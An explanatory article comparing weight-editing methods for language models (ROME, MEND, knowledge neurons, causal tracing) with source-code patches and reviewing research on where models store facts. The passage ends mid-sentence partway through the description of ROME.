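# Weight editing in language models compared with patching source code

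## What would make a weight edit equivalent to a source-code patch?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. Weight editing changes some of these numbers after training to alter one chosen piece of knowledge, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, without retraining the whole model. Developers want this because models contain mistakes and go out of date, and retraining is expensive.

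A patch is a small change to source code that corrects a fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Researchers began to speak of patching neural networks around 2020. The comparison is useful because it breaks the vague goal of correcting one fact in a model into properties that an experimenter can check.

### Why a fact has no line of its own

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight OpenAI model on which much of the early editing work ran, has 48 of these blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so that the vector at the end of "the Eiffel Tower" can carry something about the whole name. The MLP layer then processes each position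 separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the step that block $l$ carries out at each position, which comes down to

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a + m, \qquad m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(l-1)} + a))$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the running vector after block $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The function $\gamma$ rescales the input, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it into a longer vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to the original length. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. The matrices are weights and stay fixed while the model runs, but the model computes new vectors for every text.

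A knowledge base stores facts as triples (subject, relation, object), so its administrator can find (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) and overwrite it. Nothing in the model's arithmetic looks like such an entry. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) notes that a structured knowledge base allows precise queries and updates, while a language model's knowledge is only implicit and its answers vary with the phrasing of the prompt. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes that knowledge as spread across many weights and components.

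The practical trouble is that in most networks the prediction for a single input depends on all the weights, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others, as *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out. Meng and colleagues did find evidence that certain MLP layers play a large part in recalling a fact, which would narrow the search for where to edit. But even a short list of layers is a much less precise location than a line number in source code.

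### What engineers expect of a patch

Suppose that a travel program keeps its landmarks in a table. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome in that program takes two lines, in the notation that programmers use to exchange changes (minus for the line to delete, plus for the line to insert):

```diff
-    "Eiffel Tower": "Paris",
+    "Eiffel Tower": "Rome",
```

An engineer who reviews this patch expects it to change a specific file and line, and expects to be able to explain why the fault is there. The patch should be small and readable enough for a colleague to see what it does before running it. It should work however a user triggers the fault. The search box and the map read the same table, so both now give Rome, and an unchanged function that computes the country from the city now gives Italy. The patch should leave other entries alone, so the Louvre is still in Paris. It should also combine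 with other people's patches, and anyone should be able to revert it by swapping the added and removed lines.

Real patches often fall short of these expectations. A fix may cover the input in the bug report but miss a second route to the same fault, or break a feature that relied on the old behavior. Two patches that work separately can conflict, sometimes without touching the same lines, and an old patch is hard to revert once later code depends on it. It would therefore be unfair to require a weight edit to be perfect. But engineers have a good chance of finding such problems by reading the code and tracing what calls it, whereas someone editing a network has to rely almost entirely on experiments. Each expectation therefore has to be stated as a question that an experiment can answer.

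| Expected of a patch | Question about a weight edit | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| It has a location | Do identifiable weights hold the fact, and does an edit work best there? | Effect of disturbing or restoring parts of the model; success of edits at different layers |
| It is small and readable | How much changes, and can anyone predict the effect from the change? | Number of weights that change and by how much |
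| It fixes the fault for every triggering input | Does the new answer appear for the edit prompt, for rewordings and in facts that follow from it? | Efficacy, paraphrase generalization, ripple effects |
| It leaves other behavior alone | Do unrelated answers and general abilities stay as they were? | Specificity; scores on general tasks |
| It combines with other patches | Do many edits hold together, whether computed at once (batch editing) or one after another (sequential editing)? | Success and general ability after many edits |
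| It can be reverted | Does removing the change bring back the old behavior, even after later edits? | Comparison with the original model |

Weight edits fall furthest short of source-code patches in readability. *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* is the public code for ROME, the best-known locate-and-edit method, which first identifies where a fact seems to be stored and then computes a change to those weights. The user's request is as clear as any patch. It consists of a prompt template ("{} plays the sport of"), a subject ("LeBron James") and a new answer ("football"). The resulting edit changes one $W_{proj}$ matrix, which in GPT-2 XL contains about ten million numbers. That is less than one percent of the model, but no reviewer could tell from those numbers what the edit does. Reverting looks easier, at least for a single edit, because each editing function in the code returns the original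 weights along with the edited model.

### Early attempts to patch a network

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues asked how to patch a network's mistake on one sample without affecting its behavior on others, a problem that a software maintenance engineer would recognize. At the time, practitioners could either retrain from scratch with extra examples, which takes a lot of computation, or override the model's output on known bad inputs with a lookup table, which fails when the input is rephrased. Sinitsin and colleagues required a better method to have reliability (the correction takes effect), locality (other predictions stay the same) and efficiency in time and memory.

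Their answer, Editable Training, prepares a network in advance for later correction. At each training step the procedure rehearses an edit, a few steps of gradient descent toward a new label, and adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{base} + c_{edit}\,\mathcal{L}_{edit} + c_{loc}\,\mathcal{L}_{loc}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{edit}$ grows if the rehearsed edit fails, and $\mathcal{L}_{loc}$ grows if it shifts predictions on other inputs. The constants set how much each matters. Sinitsin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification dataset. Each edit assigned a random label to one of 1,000 test images. With the best of six gradient descent variants they compared, one edit to an ordinary network changed the overall error rate by 1.77 percentage points on average, or by 1.24 points when they added a penalty on changes to the most important weights.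 Editable Training reduced the change to 0.86 points and left the error rate before editing practically unchanged at 6.3 percent. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.86 points still amounts to 86 images for one edit, which would be a large side effect for a code patch.

Editable Training also doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained at great expense. De Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model be trained for editing. To fix what they called "bugs", they trained a separate network, KnowledgeEditor, which outputs a change to an existing model's weights. In their example, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, and its answers about other facts stayed the same. Because networks are highly nonlinear, even a minimal change in the weights may produce completely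 different outputs for many inputs. KnowledgeEditor's training therefore limits how much the model's predictions may change rather than the size of the weight change.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, extended the approach to larger models and described the task as "issuing patches" after deployment. A model trained in 2019, for example, might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. Their method, MEND, starts from the gradient, which is the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights to make the new answer likelier. Small auxiliary networks, trained beforehand, turn this gradient into a more targeted change. The gradient for a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has $d^2$ entries, which is too many for these networks to process directly when $d$ is around 10,000, as it is in some models.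 For a single token, however, the gradient is the product of two vectors of length $d$, so the networks need to handle only $2d$ numbers. MEND could edit models of more than ten billion weights after its networks had trained for less than a day on one graphics processor.

In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel (2023) extended the analogy from single patches to open-source development as a whole. Raffel observed that developers release a pretrained model and then never update it, whereas the Python language has taken in thousands of fixes from its contributors over decades. Raffel proposed that a community submit small updates to a shared model, test them and merge them. Version numbers would indicate how much had changed, with a "patch release" altering only a small subset of the weights and guaranteeing no significant loss on the tasks that the model supports.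 Raffel also acknowledged several obstacles. Ordinary training alters every weight at every step, so there is no short list of changes to review, and averaging the work of several contributors can make the model worse. There is also no settled way to test a contribution, because a model's outputs are more often acceptable or unacceptable for some use than simply correct. Raffel and Kandpal followed the proposal with a version-control tool for models, described in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*.

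### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The stock example of a weight edit comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of the ROME paper. The edit replaces (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) with (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). Four prompts cover most of what an experimenter wants to know about it:

- Efficacy: "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" should now give Rome. This is the prompt that the edit used.
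- Paraphrase generalization: "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" should give Rome as well.
- Specificity: "Louvre Museum is located in the city of" should still give Paris.
- Ripple effects: "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" should lead to something in Rome.

The Louvre prompt tests whether the edit simply made "Rome" more probable everywhere. Such an edit would do well on the prompts about the tower but fail this one. On the ripple prompt, an edited GPT-J (a six-billion-weight model) continued with the Vatican. Asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, it recommended a train to Rome that takes five hours and fifty minutes. No such train exists, and Meng and colleagues count this kind of guessing among the limitations of their method. These two hand-picked passages show that an edit *can* spread to related text, but not how often it does.

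To judge how close an editing method comes to a source-code patch, researchers need scores over many edits. Each edit replaces an original answer $o^c$ (such as Paris) with a new answer $o^*$ (such as Rome). Meng and colleagues define the Efficacy Score as the share of edits after which the model assigns $o^*$ a higher probability than $o^c$ on the edit prompt. The Paraphrase Score is the same share over reworded prompts. The Neighborhood Score, which measures specificity, is how often $o^c$ is still more probable than $o^*$ for nearby subjects such as the Louvre. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, which stays low if any one of them is low. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gets 22.2 for efficacy, 24.7 for paraphrases, 78.1 for the neighborhood and 30.5 overall. These scores compare only the two candidates, so an edit counts as a success even if the model ranks Rome just above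 Paris and some third word above both.

Two other scores measure longer generated text. Fluency is the entropy of the text's two- and three-word sequences, which drops when the model repeats itself. Consistency measures how closely the text's vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property, so text about the moved tower should share some vocabulary with articles about sights in Rome.

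Other papers use different names and slightly different definitions. Mitchell and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top choice, and average the results for the edit prompt and its rewordings into one figure, "edit success". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the four criteria that have since become standard: reliability, generalization, locality and portability. These correspond, in order, to efficacy, paraphrase generalization, specificity and ripple effects.

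### CounterFact, zsRE and the use of invented facts

Most published numbers come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, each specifying one false statement to edit into the model. A typical record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and one of the two paraphrase prompts puts an unrelated sentence before "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Ten neighborhood prompts test other subjects for which the original answer is true, here other native speakers of French. Meng and colleagues chose such close neighbors because an edit is most likely to unintentionally change the model's answers about subjects that resemble the edited one. Further prompts are used to have the model write freely about the edited subject.

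zsRE is older and simpler. The name stands for zero-shot relation extraction, the task for which its makers designed it, and De Cao and colleagues were the first to use it for editing. A sample record asks "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", with South America as the new answer. The paraphrase is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the check on locality is an unrelated question about a character in the soap opera *EastEnders*. Researchers usually score zsRE by plain accuracy. Its answers differ between versions. De Cao and colleagues generated plausible false ones from another model's guesses and filtered them by hand, while the version in the ROME paper asks for true facts, such as 1958 as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned.

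It may seem odd to test a repair tool by having it insert errors. The reason is that a true answer makes a poor test: the model may already give it, or be close to giving it, and then the edit gets credit for very little. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and others, who found that the usual benchmarks underestimated the difficulty of editing in just this way. A false statement that the model rates as improbable leaves less doubt about where a new answer came from. (Less, but some: the 22.2 for unedited GPT-2 XL means that it already preferred the false answer in more than a fifth of the CounterFact records.)

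Counterfactual tests could well make editing look harder than it is in practice, because they insert invented facts rather than corrections. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris conflicts with everything else the model absorbed about the tower, whereas a true correction will often agree with other things in the training text. The evidence from real errors is fairly reassuring. Mitchell and colleagues also tried MEND on some, with the true answers as targets, and report that it worked reliably. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions ("To whom was Grete Stern married?"), and applied edits only where the model had answered wrongly. By the customary scoring, edits succeeded about 96 percent of the time on QAEdit, zsRE and CounterFact alike, but success fell steeply on all three when Yang and colleagues scored the answers as they would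 be judged in ordinary use.

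## Where does a language model store a fact?

To patch the travel program, an engineer first finds the line that contains "Paris". The equivalent in a language model would be finding the weights that store (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Researchers have looked for such weights since about 2020, and the usual short summary is that facts are stored in the MLP layers around the middle of the model.

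That summary combines three claims. The first is that the model stores the fact in one place and nowhere else in its weights. The second is that the information needed for the answer can be recovered at some identifiable point in the computation. The third is that changing the weights at some place is enough to change the model's answer. For a line in a table of landmarks, all three claims hold at the same place, but in a network they need not. Much of the dispute among researchers comes from taking evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

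### MLP layers as key-value memories

The case for the MLP layers begins with their arithmetic. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read an MLP layer as a memory made of many key-value pairs. Leaving out constants, the layer turns an input vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

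The keys $k_i$ come from the layer's first matrix ($W_{fc}$) and the values $v_i$ from its second ($W_{proj}$). The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input points in the same direction as the key, so it tests for a pattern. The function $f$ turns this product into a coefficient, here by replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer returns the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Researchers also call each key-value pair a neuron, and its coefficient the neuron's activation.

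This is true of any MLP layer, even one with random weights. To test whether a trained model's keys respond to anything recognizable, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to subject matter, such as television shows.

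The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of possible next tokens. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage that most activated the key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did, and in the upper layers the agreement rose to 3.5 percent. That is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004 percent), but still too low for most values to simply contain the next word. The memories also act together. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer as a whole favored a token that none of its memories favored individually.

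An MLP layer therefore holds patterns from the training text, many of which people can interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing them with the output of sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's vectors into separately meaningful parts. But a pattern such as "text about television shows" is not a fact, and the layer's output is a sum over hundreds of entries rather than a single row looked up in a table.

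### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) went further and looked for the individual neurons that express a particular fact. They worked with BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in blanks, so they turned (Ireland, capital, Dublin) into the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they used has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each.

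They scored the neurons by a technique called integrated gradients. The ordinary gradient tells how much a tiny change in a neuron's activation would change the probability of "Dublin". It can be close to zero even for an important neuron, if the neuron's effect has already leveled off. Integrated gradients therefore raise the activation gradually from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and add up the gradients along the way:

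$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $\alpha\bar{w}$. Since only one neuron varies in this formula, the score equals the drop in probability that switching that neuron off would cause.

A neuron might score high because of the prompt's wording, so Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several prompts for each fact and kept those that scored high on most of them. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average number of neurons lay between two and five. The overall average was 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. This average doesn't measure how compact facts are, because the procedure more or less guaranteed a number in that range. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared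 with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Dublin's neurons therefore probably respond in part to the general notion of a capital.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Both changes were below 2 percent for comparison neurons, which Dai and colleagues picked only because they were highly active. The effect of suppression is partly built in, since the method selects neurons that have this effect. Better evidence comes from new sentences that Dai and colleagues collected with a search engine. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), and only 0.019 on sentences that mentioned the subject without the answer. These neurons are clearly involved in recalling the fact, but setting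 them to zero leaves most of the answer's probability intact, so the model cannot be storing the fact in these four neurons alone.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues turned from single neurons to hidden states (the running vectors $h$), and from BERT to GPT models, which write text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is Seattle:

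1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first block. The noise is three times as large as the usual variation among token vectors, and it makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

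If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. For a correct answer $o$, Meng and colleagues define a total effect and an indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{clean}[o] - P_{corrupted}[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{restored}[o] - P_{corrupted}[o]$$

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the information is. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27 percent to 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from those states. There was also an unexpected second peak at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring this one hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7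 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. A GPT model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the state at "Needle" already contains much of what the model needs to produce "Seattle" before it has processed the part of the prompt that asks for a city.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of the MLP layers, or only those of attention. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. They also restored a hidden state in a low layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values, and the restoration lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs instead did not cause this loss.

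From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties of that subject. These outputs add up across layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. On this view, $W_{proj}$ works as a single memory whose key is the whole set of activations that the subject produces, whereas the earlier account had thousands of separate keys. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

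Causal tracing is good evidence about where a model reads a fact, but not about where it stores one, because the method changes activations, not weights. A hidden state restored at layer 15 contains everything the layers below it contributed, and a window of ten layers covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. The subject's last token isn't always the decisive one. In Meng and colleagues' examples, the model's prediction of who makes Windows Media Player depends on the token "Windows", and its prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters doesn't depend on "Electric".

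To connect their maps with the weights, Meng and colleagues used ROME to write new facts at different tokens and layers. The edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to other wordings at layer 18, near the peak of the traces. The team concluded that they had found where the facts are stored.

### Why editing can work where tracing finds nothing

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores each individual fact, and it places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, the best layers for editing them should differ accordingly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 16 to 20.

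For each fact, Hase and colleagues traced the MLP layers and then made ROME edits at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect, so edits there did very slightly worse when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

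These two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME averaged above 96 percent success at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods, including two forms of fine-tuning, and five editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Even in the task designed to resemble tracing most closely, where the edit had to bring out the true answer despite a noisy subject, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE and with paraphrase scores. Hase and colleagues caution that they used short English prompts and no model larger than six billion weights.

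Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In the travel program, the equivalent would be a new line after the table lookup that replaces any result for the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". The program would then return "Rome", even though the table would still list Paris.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with a toy network how this can happen. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always returns $x$. The signal passes only through the third number, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 3 and an experimenter wants the output to be 5. The experimenter runs the network on 5 and copies over only the part of the hidden vector that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. This changes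 $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. The intervention produces the intended output by changing two numbers that played no part in the original computation.

The same thing happens in a real model, GPT-2 Small. On a task of choosing between two names, changing a single direction in one MLP layer removed 47 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Swapping all of the layer's activations did not reduce the preference and, if anything, strengthened it slightly. A ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing one direction, so it can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact is stored. This also weakens ROME's results as confirmation of the traces, although they are still evidence that middle layers are a good place to make edits.

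### Facts or ways of putting them?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether researchers had located facts at all. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, and it worked just as well. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts and were similarly concentrated.

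Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that has no grammatical number but tends to appear with plural nouns. It rarely changed which form the model preferred. In the most affected test set, the model preferred the correct form in 94.8 percent of cases, down from 100 percent. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases.

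ROME changed answers much more reliably, but the changes were narrow. After an edit that had GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Causal traces of grammatical agreement and of many facts did not show the separate early and late peaks. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", and that calling these knowledge is a mistake.

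The grammar result is hard to dispute. If a couple of neurons also control the agreement between "these" and a plural noun, then such concentration is not evidence of anything special about facts. The conclusion about knowledge is more debatable. Failed edits show what ROME wrote, which may be cruder than what training had stored. Training may also store separately what people would count as one fact. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement starting from Seattle need separate edits.

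A related criticism concerns the assumption that different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons, which Dai and colleagues had built into their filter. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested it. They found the neurons for each wording separately and computed a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

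In Llama 3 8B, 77 percent of facts fell below their cutoff according to all three search methods that they tried. The share was 55 percent in Llama 2 7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on where one draws the line, but the scores themselves are low everywhere. Even the facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores below 0.2. Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the neurons to zero. The results for Llama 3, with specificity and paraphrase generalization on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

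| Neurons erased | Type of fact | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | Consistent | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Those for one wording | Inconsistent | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | Consistent | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Those for all wordings | Inconsistent | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons for one wording barely affected the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording affected more of them, but also seriously damaged the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called *query localization*, in which neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and attention determines which neurons become active.

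A possible objection is that the search methods are noisy. Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting a neuron as shared if it turned up for at least two of the wordings. Erasure was also weak overall, scoring only about 0.3 even on the wording that had supplied the neurons. Still, for most, though perhaps not all, of the facts tested, their results rule out using a short list of neurons as the address of a fact.

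### What attention contributes

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information on its way to the answer, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their main tool was to block attention between chosen tokens over a few neighboring layers and see how far the probability of the right answer fell. They describe recall in three steps:

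- Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many properties of the subject. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that this vector most favors are words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88 percent, and switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.
- Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent.
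- In somewhat higher layers, attention at the last token extracts the one property that fits the relation. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60 percent.

In the last step, attention does more than copy the answer. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th among all tokens on average in the subject's vector, but first in attention's output. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output ranked the right answer first for 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. In 30 percent of these extractions (39 percent in GPT-J), the weights of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, already linked the subject to the answer. These last two figures are approximate because they come from the vectors of isolated tokens, but they suggest that some of the storage is in attention weights, which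 ROME never edits.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks the extraction down further. For a prompt such as "LeBron James plays the sport of", some attention heads promote properties of James, whether or not they are relevant. Others promote sports in general, whoever the subject is, and mixed heads do both. The right answer gets the highest score because it is the one these contributions have in common, so no single component needs to contain the complete triple.

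The importance of attention may vary between models. Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first layers of GPT-J had strong effects at the subject's last token, and thought that attention might play a larger part in storing facts in that model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggests instead that these layers only assemble the subject's name from its tokens. In that paper's tests, holding attention at its corrupted values made little difference to recall, which favors the second explanation.

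### A defense of localization

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept the criticism of causal tracing. In their tests, fine-tuning only the components selected by tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they attribute this to tracing rather than to localization in general. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it tends to favor those that extract and format an answer, and editing those can leave the underlying information in place.

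Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage instead. Using a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's hidden states, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so there they identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLP layers that feed these components most. They edited 16 or 64 facts at a time by fine-tuning, and let the same number of weights change for each method of locating facts.

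In Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, made the old answers harder to bring back by retraining, and had fewer side effects. These results don't overturn the findings of Hase and colleagues, who tested a different way of locating facts and mostly different ways of editing them. But they make it less likely that understanding where recall happens is of no use to an editor, which is the pessimistic reading of those findings. Edits in many places can change the answer to a prompt, but the location seems to matter for changing what the model can draw on in other formats.

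### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly still treats the MLP layers as the main place where a model stores facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that facts are stored there, though the editing studies are weaker evidence if an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes MLP layers as the main place where a model adds facts to its vectors, but notes that meaningful features rarely correspond to single neurons. When *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on models that take spoken questions, the MLP effects again peaked in the middle layers of the language model, but part of the relevant information was in the audio encoder.

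*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that multiple layers perform the lookup together. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Tracing them with windows of ten layers gave two peaks, one in layers 0 to 8 and one in layers 18 to 25. Testing the layers one at a time made the later peak disappear, because it was the sum of many small, redundant contributions. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, and only the first attention layer stood out, at 0.23. MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.78, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 0.94. In these models, then, a block of early layers performs the lookup, with attention preparing the input. Meng and colleagues also needed ten-layer windows to see an effect of MLP layers, so their peak may be a sum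 of small contributions too.

There is some evidence that recall can start from a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, single neurons in early MLP layers that each respond to one particular person or thing and on which the recall of facts about it depends. Six other models had candidate entity cells, but the evidence that recall depended on them was weaker. An entity cell for the Eiffel Tower would correspond to the tower as a whole, so changing it would affect everything the model can recall about the tower.

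*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in Qwen-based models depends most on early attention layers. This need not contradict the evidence for entity cells, because early attention may have to put the name together before an MLP neuron can respond to it. Blocking either would then disrupt recall. The paper recommends targeting attention more than MLP layers when editing such models. Hase and colleagues' results are a reason to test that advice first, because ROME often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little of the fact.

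## How do locate-and-edit methods rewrite a fact?

The three best-known locate-and-edit methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat $W_{proj}$ ($W$ for short) as a single memory that maps a key $k$ (the layer's activations at a token) to a value $v = Wk$. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600. Each method picks a key that represents the subject, finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, and changes $W$ so that it maps this key to this value.

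ROME does this for one fact in one layer, which Meng and colleagues set to layer 18 for GPT-2 XL.

### Choosing the key and the value

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME runs the model on texts that end with the tower's name and records the key at the last token of the name. This key varies a little with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over several random beginnings $x_j$, which the model itself generates:

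$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject. Meng and colleagues list ten beginnings of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens in their settings. Without any beginnings, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding longer ones made almost no difference.

The key represents only the subject, because at the end of "Eiffel Tower" the model has not yet processed the words that specify whether the prompt is about the tower's city or its height. The value therefore has to encode the relation, and a new value affects everything the layer contributes about the tower.

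No formula gives the right value, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It leaves all the weights as they are, replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ to minimize

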